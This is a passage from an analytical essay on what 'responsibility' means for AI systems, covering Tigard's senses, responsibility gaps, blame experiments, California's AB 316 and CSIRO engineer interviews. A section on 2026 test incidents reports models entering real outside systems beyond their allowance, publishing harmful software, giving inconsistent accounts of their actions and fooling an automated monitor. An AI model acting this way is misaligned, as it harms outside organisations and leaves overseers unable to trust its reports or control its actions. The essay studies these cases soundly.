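Porter and colleagues come close to Hart's view when they connect the virtue with serious efforts to fulfil moral duties. But they also cite an observation by the philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist that supports Boxer. Roles are often definite and assigned by others, whereas the virtue is more open-ended and people take it on voluntarily. Tigard's list is better than Hart's on this point, especially for discussions of "responsible AI", where people so often use the word as praise.

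### Several relations under one label

The descriptive sense is more vulnerable, because it covers several relations and often some hold without the others. In 1595 a court in Leiden tried a dog called Provetie for killing a child. The dog had slightly bitten the child's hand while snatching meat from it, and the child later died of an infection. Nobody claimed that the dog had intended or foreseen any harm, but the court found it guilty and had it publicly hanged. The dog had caused the death and was legally liable for it, but it couldn't explain itself and hardly deserved blame. Either yes or no would therefore be a fair answer to whether Provetie was responsible for the death.

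Verb tense helps a little in telling the senses apart. Hart noticed that when we say a living person *was* responsible for a loss, we tend to mean that they caused it, while *is* responsible suggests that they are liable for it. But Boxer points out that once the person has died, "was" fits both meanings. It would therefore be unwise to base a legal duty on tense.

Tigard's best reply is that he wants anyone who uses the descriptive sense to say in what ways the person is responsible, and a careful answer will separate cause, blame and liability. He could add that the longer lists also combine different kinds of responsibility. The Edinburgh Declaration treats being accountable and being answerable as one type, and Vincent's "outcome responsibility" is roughly what someone can be blamed for. Neither list has a separate entry for the responsibility of a careful lorry driver who owes the dead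 child's parents an answer but deserves no blame.

This reply partly succeeds. It makes the descriptive sense the first step of a classification, so the complaint is justified only against people who stop there. But a reader in a hurry is likely to do so, because "The company is responsible for the leak" sounds complete on its own.

### The labels again

Tigard's names are more confusing alongside van de Poel's, because both men use "normative" and "descriptive" but divide the senses differently. Structure magazine reports that van de Poel's descriptive senses are cause, role, authority and capacity. His normative ones are virtue, obligation, answerability, blameworthiness and liability. So blameworthiness is normative for van de Poel but falls under the descriptive sense for Tigard. An engineer who knows only one list could misunderstand a colleague who uses the other.

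Van de Poel's usage is closer to the ordinary philosophical one, by which all three of Tigard's senses involve norms. But the division doesn't depend on the names. If we called the senses "praise", "duty" and "answering for what happened", every example would stay in the same category. Tigard is also right to want a neutral word for the last sense, because people can be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Davis uses this point well in answering some writers who argue that nobody can blame individual engineers for a disaster because too many people had a hand in the work. By the same argument, nobody could give engineers credit when a bridge stands for a century, and nobody seems to want that conclusion.

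### Where capacity belongs

Four of the six lists have an entry for capacity, though Davis's calls it "competency". Tigard mentions capacity only in his definition of the descriptive sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides individual responsibility into four areas, which are Tigard's three senses plus capacity: responsible agency, responsibility for past actions, responsibility for future ones, and responsibility as a virtue.

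There are good reasons to give capacity its own heading. Someone can have the capacity before they have done anything to answer for. Capacity also affects both duties and blame. In her 2009 paper *Responsibility*, Vincent argues that seventeen-year-old John has more duties than his little sister Jane partly because he is capable of more, and that he can be blamed for more as a result. If she is right, capacity doesn't belong to the descriptive sense alone.

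Leaving out competency also hides an ambiguity. Davis illustrates competency with "he's a responsible person", meaning that he is rational. Tigard's "Alex is a responsible young adult" looks almost the same but is a compliment. Calling an AI system "not a responsible agent" might mean that it misbehaves or that it is not the kind of thing anyone could blame, and the three senses cover only the first meaning.

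In Tigard's defence, capacity is a condition for being responsible, and a list of senses need not include every condition. This is roughly why Porter and colleagues omit it. They assume that the people in their examples have understanding, reason and self-control, which is reasonable for engineers and ships' officers. It would be a poor assumption about a young child, and for an AI system it would assume the very point in dispute. Capacity therefore needs its own name whenever someone might dispute that it is present.

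Even then, a lack of capacity does not always excuse. Alex may have been too drunk to drive safely by the time Alex hit the pedestrian. Vincent follows the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who would look back to a time when the driver could still respond to reasons. Alex was sober before the first drink, and cannot use the drunkenness as an excuse if Alex was responsible for getting drunk.

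### The person to whom it is owed

Tigard describes a responsible person as worthy of "others' responses" but doesn't specify who those others are. Van de Poel's formula for a duty includes them as B, to whom A owes something. Devitt reports that the Edinburgh Declaration goes further and treats responsibility as a relation rather than a property of an agent or a system. It refers to the "ongoing, evolving duties of care that publics rightly expect". *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* calls the two sides of responsibility the "agent" and the "patient".

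The omission matters because an answer that satisfies one person may be useless to another. If a crewless ship sinks a fishing boat, the ship's owner can give its insurer a full account of the repair costs and the state of the hull without telling the fishermen's families why nobody stopped the ship. Saying only that the owner "has answered for the accident" conceals that the families are still waiting for an explanation.

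Tigard could reply that "to whom?" is a further question about a duty or an answer, not another meaning of the word. That seems correct. "The owner is responsible to the families for the collision" uses "responsible" in the same sense as "the owner is responsible for the collision" and adds who is owed the duty or the answer. The three senses can therefore stay as they are, provided that people who use them also ask "to whom?" Praise is different, since we can call someone a responsible young adult without having in mind anyone they owe something to.

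The question doesn't always have a simple answer. The paper on explaining AI decisions considers an algorithm that has picked up a bias from the English language. Everyone who speaks or has spoken English might then share some of the responsibility, and many of them might also be owed an explanation. The paper calls this kind of collective responsibility controversial, and it would be hard to write into a contract.

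### How the senses support one another

A claim about responsibility in one sense often supports a claim in another. On Vincent's account, judgments about what people are responsible for depend on what they caused and what their roles required. Roles matter because outcomes have so many causes. When a swimmer drowns, thousands of people have failed to save him. We single out the lifeguard because watching that stretch of water was her job, and because if she had not taken the job, someone else would have been watching or the beach would have been closed.

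A failed duty doesn't lead straight to blame. In van de Poel's view, someone reasonably suspected of doing wrong must account for their actions and show that they are not to blame. Blame is fitting only if they have neither of the traditional excuses, ignorance and compulsion.

The way we state a duty also affects how easily we can hold someone to account. The developer of the supermarket's CV software may have had a specific duty to run a bias test every month. If it skipped the test, but the ranking was unfair for a reason the test would not have revealed, the breach did not cause the harm. Suppose instead that the developer owed the applicants a ranking free of age bias and did nothing to ensure it. Van de Poel thinks this is enough to make the developer answer for the unfair ranking, even if nobody can prove that proper supervision would have prevented it. An open-ended duty may be harder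 to inspect in advance, but it makes it easier for the applicants to hold the developer to account afterwards.

Praise also depends on duties, since we call people responsible largely because they have long kept theirs. Porter and colleagues say much the same of people who consistently meet or exceed the standards of care others can expect. A good record can reduce the penalty for a lapse. In Vincent's taxonomy, a person's virtue can affect how heavy a burden they should bear, but not whether the harm was their doing.

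These connections help to settle arguments. Two people who disagree about whether an operator is responsible for an accident may agree about everything except what her job required. Once they see this, they can check her contract instead of arguing about her character.

### Why none of the senses implies another

A claim in one sense can support a claim in another without guaranteeing it. Each of the six possible inferences has a counterexample.

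| True | Not true | Case |
|---|---|---|
| She is a responsible person. | She had a duty in this matter. | A careful engineer has no duty to test a rival company's ship. |
| She is a responsible person. | She is responsible for the outcome. | The rival's ship crashes, and she had no part in it. |
| He had a duty. | He is a responsible person. | Hart's drunken captain |
| She had a duty. | She is responsible for the outcome. | A lifeguard is on duty at one beach when a swimmer drowns at another. |
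| Alex is responsible for the outcome. | Alex is a responsible person. | Alex, after the pedestrian's death |
| She is responsible for the outcome. | She had a duty to bring it about. | A passer-by risks her own life to pull a stranger from a river. |

If Boxer is right that only someone with duties can be responsible or irresponsible, then the praise does imply that a person has some duties, though not any particular one. And the passer-by example shows only that people can deserve *credit* without having had a duty. Blame, on Porter and colleagues' account, does require that someone fell short of a moral duty or of a general standard of care.

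Criticizing someone's character doesn't imply blame either. Vincent's 2009 paper discusses people who cannot stop making hurtful remarks, perhaps because of an old head injury. We may reasonably call such a person nasty, but if they are not responsible for the injury, it would be wrong to blame them for the remarks.

After an accident, the most damaging inference is from "she is responsible for this" to "she must have done something wrong". Suppose an engineer writes the collision-avoidance software for the crewless ship. She tests it thoroughly, asks colleagues to look for mistakes and tells the owner in writing what it cannot do. A radar unit from a reputable supplier then fails in a way no available test could have revealed, and her software steers the ship into the fishing boat. She is a responsible person and fulfilled her duty, but her work was among the causes of the deaths. If Kiener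 is right, she owes the families an answer, and a truthful one will show that she is not to blame.

She may owe them more than an answer. In *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, Adams (2014) argues that people can become responsible for a bad outcome because someone ran a risk that was "reasonable and right to run". He thinks that an obligation to repair harm without having been at fault typically extends an earlier responsibility to prevent such harm, and that its moral force comes largely from people counting on one another. The fishermen were counting on whoever sent an empty ship across their path. Adams also thinks that people often share responsibility for outcomes, so the engineer need not bear it alone. The owner and the supplier took the same risk, and they can better afford to pay.

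In a television documentary about the collapse of New York's Twin Towers, the structural engineer Leslie Robertson asked himself aloud whether he felt guilty and began to nod as he said it, though his words were more guarded. One interpretation is that he was willing to take some of the blame but did not think it proper for other people to blame him. Calling him simply "responsible" or "not responsible" would lose that difference.

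### Choosing a division

Tigard's three senses are most useful for noticing that a sentence could mean several things. "Our company is responsible for safe AI" might be a boast, a promise or a claim to have produced safe AI. Three meanings are much easier to remember and try in turn than nine. For a sentence about a child or a machine, it is worth adding capacity and using the encyclopedia's four senses.

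Engineers planning a project have different needs. Structure magazine argues that engineering ethics should focus mainly on authority, capacity, virtue and obligation, since these can help prevent an accident, whereas blame and liability come afterwards. Van de Poel's list lets a project manager ask who has the authority to stop the work and whether that person is also obliged to do so. Tigard's possessive sense covers only the obligation, but a safety officer who is obliged to prevent accidents can't reliably do so without the authority to stop work.

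Accident investigators need the finest division. Porter and colleagues separate the kinds of responsibility and also seven kinds of thing that someone might be responsible for: the decisions, actions and omissions of an AI system, those of people and institutions, and the consequences. In their example, a fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed vessel, they first ask what caused what.

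In a collision like that, the ship's software might have misclassified the other vessel as open water, an operator on shore might have failed to take over, and a manager might have approved autonomous sailing on a crowded route. For each event, an investigator can ask who helped cause it, who had a duty to prevent it, who must explain it, and who, if anyone, is to blame or liable. The operator may have to answer for her failure to take over but not for the manager's approval. If the investigator asks only who was responsible for the collision, the operator is likely to have to answer for both.

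## Whether an AI system can itself be responsible

After a collision at sea, an investigator can question the operator, the manager and the engineer. The ship's software also helped cause the collision by mistaking another vessel for open water, but few investigators would think to ask it to explain itself. Whether they are right to leave it out depends on the sense of "responsible". A reason not to blame a system may not be a reason to withhold praise, so we should ask separately whether it can deserve praise, have duties or answer for outcomes.

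Of the three senses of responsibility, the one used as praise is the easiest to grant to an AI system. If it takes only a tendency to behave acceptably, as Tigard's definition allows, a well-behaved system can deserve it. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, explains why someone might still withhold that praise. On what Dai calls the "mechanistic" view, an agent is anything that represents its surroundings, has goals and acts when the two don't match, so even a simple robot qualifies. On the "volitional" view, which Dai takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent also considers what kind of person an action would make it. Someone may refuse to do a cowardly thing, for example, because she wants to be brave. A computer that calculates a payroll has no such wish. Its purpose comes from its users, and would change if they used the same program to calculate pi.

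Some developers now have a model judge its own answers against written principles during training, which looks a little like the self-examination Taylor has in mind. Dai replies that people wrote the principles, so the system's purpose still comes from them. But eight-year-old Jane presumably got her standards from her parents, and we still praise her. Dai's stronger point is that no test could show whether a system cares what it becomes, so anyone who praises a system for more than its record is guessing.

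### The argument from voluntary action

Most writers hold that AI systems can have tasks but not duties. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems can neither have duties nor be blamed, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. In their view, companies can choose to act otherwise, because a company's moral agency ultimately comes down to that of its members, who act voluntarily.

The argument depends on what "cannot choose" means. It can't just mean that a system's design and inputs determine what it does, since people's choices have causes too. But if it means that no reason could lead the system to act differently, it is false of current models, which often change course when someone gives them new information. Porter and colleagues need a meaning between these two, such as the inability to act for reasons of one's own, which other philosophers cite.

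Other arguments assume much of their conclusion. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing as the five conditions for deserving blame, and concludes that AI meets only the causal one. But it begins by denying that AI is a moral agent, and its conclusions about knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing follow largely from that.

### List and Pettit's three conditions

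The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit were interested in whether groups such as companies can be responsible, so they needed conditions that did not presuppose a human being. Dai quotes them from their book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent is fit to be held responsible if and only if:

- it faces a choice between doing something good or bad, right or wrong;
- it has the understanding and evidence it needs to judge the options;
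- it has the control it needs to choose between them.

Dai accepts that a language model might meet the conditions about choice and judgment, but doubts that it has enough control. A model that writes "A is better than B" has not done A. It does control its own text, but that could make it responsible only for particular passages, not for a pattern of harm that emerges across thousands of them.

Dai's point that a model merely writes "A is better than B" was stronger in April 2024, when Dai made it. Models now commonly work as agents that run programs, send messages and change files, so they often carry out the option they rate higher. The point about patterns has weakened less. If a model's advice is slightly worse for older people, the problem may not be visible in any single answer, and the model did not choose the training that caused it.

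Dai also asks how anyone could penalise a model that did deserve blame. A penalty should shape the offender's future behaviour. Developers can retrain a model, but this looks like ordinary product improvement, and they must already know how the model ought to behave.

### Tigard on holding machines responsible

Tigard thinks people can do more than this. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he uses contemporary theories of responsibility to show how people might hold AI systems responsible. He draws on P.F. Strawson, whose influence Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. Before Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", philosophers commonly assumed that we must first establish whether someone is responsible, and that this determines whether we may hold them responsible. Strawson argued instead that practices such as resentment and gratitude come first,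 and that being responsible means being a suitable participant in them.

This lets Tigard ask which of our practices could work on a machine. Sanctions and correction might work if the machine can learn from them. He admits that this departs from the full responsibility we ascribe to people, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, a reply to a critic, Tigard (2021) adds that AI systems are not similar enough to us to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility.

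The proposal fits his definition of the descriptive sense, which requires a capacity that makes someone worthy of others' responses but does not require the response to be blame. If correction is enough, a system that learns can be responsible in a weak way. A puppy that chews a shoe is also a fitting target for a firm "no", but nobody thinks it owes the shoe's owner an explanation. Calling a machine responsible in this way means that correcting it may do some good, but it does not give an injured person an explanation or compensation.

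### Answering to a forum

Accountability requires more than correction. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) calls an agent accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent and impose sanctions. Kun's model is Magna Carta, under which 25 elected barons could demand that the king of England put right an abuse and could use force if he refused. Kun argues that too much of today's AI meets none of these conditions, because the people it affects cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or punish it.

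Yet when Kun describes how to improve matters, the forum often questions "a responsible party", such as the developer. Regulators can audit and fine a company whether or not its product can take part in a discussion. That would make the company accountable *for* its AI, which is a more modest aim than making the AI itself accountable.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) go further and consider what a software agent would need to take part in accountability itself, whether with a person or another program. It would have to anticipate that it may be called to account, decide which records to keep, explain or justify what it did, and change how it works afterwards. An agent designed to avoid sanctions would also put more effort into the goals it must account for. They offer a research agenda rather than a finished system, but parts of it seem feasible. For example,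 the agent that kept declining a student's requests for supervision could at least have reported which instructions it was following.

Kun insists that there is no accountability without sanctions, but sanctions are harder to apply to an AI system because it has no money to pay a fine and no career to lose.

### Personhood as a practical tool

One answer is that an AI system could be responsible if it were given something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because doing so is useful. A society could grant these separately. For example, it could make an AI system open to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

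Leibo and colleagues compare AI agents to ships. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If no owner comes forward to settle the claim, the court can sell the vessel or its cargo to pay it. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then harms someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

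If they are right, AI systems lack legal duties only because no legislature has given them any. Porter and colleagues could accept this, since their legal argument rests on current law. They would still say that an arrested ship has neither neglected a moral duty nor deserved blame. That seems correct, since the court sells the ship to pay those with claims against it.

The comparison also has practical limits. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas someone can copy software in seconds and run it with an almost empty account. Leibo and colleagues recognise part of the problem and want each agent to have a stable identity, perhaps through registration. A legislature would also need to require each agent to hold adequate funds. Otherwise companies could give risky work to agents with no money and leave victims to sue the agents.

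### The responsibility gap

Without such a law, a harm might leave nobody to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because in some cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Drawing on Oimann and Tollon's account of both, we can set out the argument like this:

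1. People are fitting targets of blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some AI systems behave in ways that nobody who builds, owns or uses them can adequately control or foresee.
3. When such a system causes harm, none of these people is therefore a fitting target of blame.
4. The system is not a fitting target either, because it is not a moral agent.
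5. So there can be harms that seem to call for blame although nobody is a fitting target of it.

In Sparrow's version, the weapon has enough autonomy to clear its developers and commanders of responsibility, but not enough to bear responsibility itself.

This argument does not imply that anyone lacked a duty. Suppose the developer of the crewless ship's software had a duty to test it on small boats and did so thoroughly, but the software still mistook a fishing boat for open water in a way that no one could have foreseen. The families have nobody to blame, even though the developer fulfilled its duty. The gap therefore concerns only one part of the descriptive sense, which is blame. The software still caused the deaths, a strict liability law could still make the company pay, and on Kiener's account of answerability the developer still owes the families an explanation.

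New duties would therefore not close the gap as long as everyone fulfilled them. They might save lives, which matters more, but there would still be no one to blame after an unforeseeable accident.

If the developer had skipped the tests, there would be no gap, because she would be to blame. The argument therefore applies to fewer accidents than it may seem. Elaine Herzberg's death, for example, involved a negligent driver and well-documented engineering failures. Developers can also often foresee a kind of mistake even when they cannot foresee the particular one.

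### Replies to the gap

In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", published online in 2020, Tigard argues that there is no gap because there are several kinds of responsibility. If blame is only one of several fitting responses, we can still respond in other ways when there is nobody to blame. This answers the claim that nobody is responsible *in any way*, but it is less effective against someone who specifically wants a culprit. John Danaher, for example, worries that people look to the law to satisfy their wish for retribution and will lose trust in it if it has nobody to punish. An explanation from the company may not satisfy them.

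Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether someone could close one by declaring themselves responsible. People can give permission just by consenting, so perhaps they can take on responsibility in a similar way. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a military commander can and must accept, in advance, liability to blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Kiener rejects this but thinks people can make themselves *answerable*, either before or after the harm happens.

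The difference is plausible. A commander does not become careless by saying "blame me", and punishing her for something she could not have prevented still seems unfair. But if she promises to answer the families' questions, they are entitled to hold her to it. Such a declaration is most useful when the speaker had no earlier connection to the harm. For example, someone who buys a shipping company a year after the collision did not cause it, but she can commit to answering for it. However, this approach depends on someone volunteering. Kiener's later account of strict answerability, which requires no declaration, is more useful against a company that prefers to say nothing.

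Sceptics about blame give a more radical reply. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) assumes that responsibility gaps arise where people use AI, but denies that AI causes them or that they threaten anything we should care about. Gogoshin argues against "basic desert", the idea that people deserve blame simply because they knowingly did wrong, whatever good or harm the blame will do. If nobody deserves blame in this way, the gap existed long before AI. Gogoshin also cites evidence that blaming people does harm, and would rather we examine the people and agendas behind AI systems than search for a culprit.

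We can pursue several of these aims without blame. Courts can order compensation, and regulators can take a dangerous product off the market. But the sceptic's reply also implies that Hart's drunken captain does not deserve blame, and many people will find that harder to accept than an occasional responsibility gap.

Oimann and Tollon explain why these disputes persist. People who believe in the responsibility gap start from capacities such as control and autonomy, and find that nobody has the right ones. Many who deny the gap start, like Strawson, from our practices of holding each other responsible, which can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon found no author who started from practices and still believed in the gap. But practices can be mistaken, as they would be if people began to blame toddlers. Defenders of the practice-based approach therefore add that a response must be fitting,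 not just common. They still have more reason than their opponents to care how people actually respond to AI.

### The bail experiments

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two online experiments that tested this, each with about 200 Americans. They used real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts had a risk-scoring program called COMPAS to help them decide whether to release defendants on bail. Each participant read about eight defendants. An AI program or a human judge advised the judge who made the decision in the first experiment, and made the decision in the second. Participants then rated, from –3 to 3, how much they agreed with statements about eight notions of responsibility.

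| Notion | What the statement said about the AI or human | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | It should ensure a good outcome. | Higher for humans |
| Task | Achieving the outcome is its job. | Higher for humans |
| Authority | It is in charge. | Higher for humans |
| Power | It has the necessary skills. | Higher for humans |
| Answerability | It should justify its advice or decision. | Slightly higher for human advisers; no clear difference between decision-makers |
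| Cause | Its advice or decision led to the outcome. | Similar |
| Blame or praise | It deserves blame or praise for the outcome. | Blame similar; more praise for human decision-makers |
| Liability | It should compensate those harmed. | Similar |

Participants thus distinguished Tigard's possessive sense from his descriptive one. They gave humans more possessive responsibility than AI systems, but gave both similar levels of cause, blame and liability. The experiments did not test the normative sense. Lima and colleagues left out responsibility as a virtue because they could not easily adapt it to AI, and the praise in the table is for a particular outcome, not for a virtue.

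Participants blamed AI about as much as humans, but they were reluctant to blame either. They gave their lowest ratings to blame and liability and their highest to answerability, for AI and humans alike. Participants were also younger and more liberal than the American public, so the results may not hold for the public as a whole.

Oddly, participants assigned the AI less duty than human judges but no less blame. Lima and colleagues suggest that people decide on blame by first asking who caused the outcome, and participants saw AI and human judges as causing it to a similar degree. This explanation describes how people reason, but it doesn't show that the AI deserved the blame.

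### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the bail experiments exactly, and related studies disagree. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite a 2025 healthcare study by Qiao and colleagues that also found similar judgments of cause and blame. In research on self-driving cars, people have tended to blame the machine more than the human.

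Carro and Lagnado's five experiments suggest that blame depends on who chose to do wrong. When a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack bank accounts, participants rated the system's blame at an average of 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the user's blame at about 87 and the system's at 47. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, a person who was told by an AI system to make money and chose hacking was rated at about 94, compared with about 74 for a system that made the same choice.

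This differs from the equal blame in the bail experiments, perhaps because hacking a bank is plainly a crime, while a bail decision that turns out badly may be an honest mistake. Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants judged the developer a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. So people can regard a system as a cause in its own right without excusing its developer.

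An AI system cannot be a defendant, so any legal blame must fall on someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first they could divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% gave some to the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company.

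Under the rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. A juror who blames the machine may therefore cost the victim all of her compensation if even a little of the blame also shifts to her.

### California's AB 316

Companies have a reason to encourage jurors to blame the machine, and California has restricted one way of doing so. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant can no longer argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters, and the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of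 Commerce among its opponents.

The law does not make developers liable for everything their systems do. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may show that another person or entity was at fault. The claimant still has to prove her case.

AB 316 therefore addresses only part of the gap argument. A company can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the system acted on its own, but it can still argue that no one could have foreseen what the system would do. If that is true and the company took ordinary care, an injured person suing for negligence may still lose. The law also doesn't stop jurors from shifting the machine's share of the blame to the victim. It doesn't address whether an AI system is a moral agent, because it only governs what human and corporate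 defendants may argue in court.

### The 2026 test incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models entered other organisations' real computer systems. In each, a model was attempting a security exercise built by the same outside partner. It had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

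In the normative sense, it is reasonable to call some of this behaviour irresponsible. Anthropic itself wrote of "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", by which it meant that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. In a simulated version of such an exercise, the model that had published the harmful software took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models seem less irresponsible, though Anthropic warns that simulated behaviour may not carry over to the real world.

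In the possessive sense, the models had the task of finding a hidden piece of information, but their instructions did not specify which systems they were allowed to enter. People and companies had the duty to keep the exercise off the internet, and Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if they had isolated it properly. Anthropic also says that a model should behave well when other protections fail. On Porter and colleagues' view, that cannot be the model's duty, so we should read it as a standard that Anthropic must build its models to meet. Better configuration alone would not be enough. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access, and that model also took unauthorised actions.

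The descriptive sense is the most difficult because, although the configuration mistake and the models' conduct both caused the break-ins, it is unclear whether the break-ins were the models' own doing. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. A person who honestly believed that would have a good excuse. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers replayed parts of the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model that had published the harmful software generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The model that had attacked the company with the matching name became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

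So at least one of these systems responded to something like a moral reason, which makes it harder to argue that AI systems cannot act otherwise. But this response does not show that the system understood why breaking in was wrong.

The models would also be unreliable sources for a forum trying to establish what they had done. The one that published the harmful software gave inconsistent answers about its actions, and it admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. In a later test, its written reasoning convinced one of Anthropic's automated monitors that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

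People therefore have to answer for what an AI system does. Anthropic notified the organisations affected, published its findings and agreed to give METR, the independent evaluator, access to its records and staff. Publishing a report lets a company choose which questions to address, so METR's investigation comes closer to accountability, although Anthropic had to agree to it.

A responsibility gap is hard to find here. Someone made a mistake in setting up the exercises, and Anthropic had reported milder forms of both tendencies in earlier models, so it could have foreseen the general kind of harm, if not these particular break-ins. That leaves open how much blame Anthropic and its partner each deserve. If one of the organisations sued Anthropic in California, AB 316 would prevent the company from arguing in its defence that its model had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that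 its partner was partly at fault.

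## What AI engineers say responsibility means

The engineers who built an AI system are often best placed to explain why it went wrong. Several research teams have asked engineers what they think they are responsible for. Most of those interviewed accept a duty to do their technical work well, but many think someone else should answer for what happens once the system is in use.

### Twenty-one interviews at CSIRO

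Only one of these teams used Tigard's three senses. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Qinghua Lu and five colleagues at CSIRO drew on interviews with 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Twelve led a team or group. Each participant received a summary of the Australian Government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles before the interview, and the researchers later sorted the responses by principle.

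Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, privacy and security in 17, accountability in 13, and human-centred values in only three. These counts don't measure how much people cared about each principle, because the interviewers began with the three or four principles most relevant to each person's work (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*). Someone who never mentioned accountability may have had more to say about privacy.

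Sanderson's paper, also from CSIRO, describes the same interviews. The dates, lengths, job titles and theme counts match, and some quotations appear in both papers under the same participant numbers. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence, though they quote different remarks and sometimes interpret the same remark differently.

All the participants worked for one organisation, and most worked on research projects. Lu and colleagues believe the results apply to most teams developing AI, whereas Sanderson and colleagues say only that they can be relevant to many. The second claim is safer, because a scientist who builds a forecasting model for one client knows who will use it, while an engineer working on a public chatbot does not.

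### Findings 6 and 7

Lu and colleagues found that projects either left out requirements for responsible AI or mostly stated them as high-level objectives, without specifying outputs or outcomes that anyone could verify (Finding 6). Their example comes from a participant, P9, who described a project to improve yield forecasts for a species of grass. P9 said the project leader might present this aim at the start, and that people "do feel good" about work that benefits the environment.

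This is closest to responsibility in the normative sense. The aim gives the team a reason to think well of the project, but nobody owes anyone a particular environmental result, so nobody can fail to deliver it. Lu and colleagues quote only P9's remark in support of Finding 6, and they don't report how many projects had the same problem.

Finding 7 concerns the word "responsible". Lu and colleagues observed that their interviewees touched on all three of Tigard's senses and considered them all important. They do not report how many people used each sense, or which remarks expressed which sense. The numbered finding only lists the three senses, with "normative" misprinted as "normal", so its truth does not depend on the interviews.

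Two quotations accompany the finding, and neither contains the word "responsible". The participants had read the government's principles, not Tigard's definitions, and the researchers introduced his senses. Finding 7 therefore shows that someone who knows the three senses can recognise them in what engineers say, but not that the engineers would have drawn the same distinctions themselves.

The table sorts some remarks from both papers by the sense they fit best.

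| Participant | Remark | Closest sense | Who is responsible, on this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| P9 | People feel good about projects that help the environment. | Normative | Nobody in particular |
| P12 | A drone's pilot may flick the off switch and get no reaction. | Possessive | The pilot, who may be unable to do what the rules require |
| P14 | Indigenous partners said they must benefit from the process, not just its outcome. | Possessive | The project team |
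| P11 | Whether the system works in ten years is "not under our control". | Possessive or descriptive | Not the developers |
| P12 | Those who create a technology are as responsible for what happens to it as those who decide how to use it. | Descriptive | Creators and users alike |
| P2 | When a wrong prediction causes a loss, who is responsible? | Descriptive | Unsettled; P2 wants a framework to decide |

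### The drone and the ten-year-old system

P12's remark about the drone is easier to follow in Sanderson and colleagues' longer version. Under the rules P12 described, a human pilot must manage the flight, so a drone that can follow a target by itself needs a pilot who monitors it and can switch that mode off at any time. P12 asked what happens if the pilot flicks the switch but the drone doesn't react, perhaps because the radio link has failed.

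The pilot then has a duty that she cannot fulfil, like a driver who must take over a self-driving car but has no time to do so. If she flicked the switch promptly, she is hardly to blame for a crash. The engineers who designed the radio link could more easily have prevented it, for instance by making the drone land when it loses contact. This fits P12's other remark, that creators are as responsible as users.

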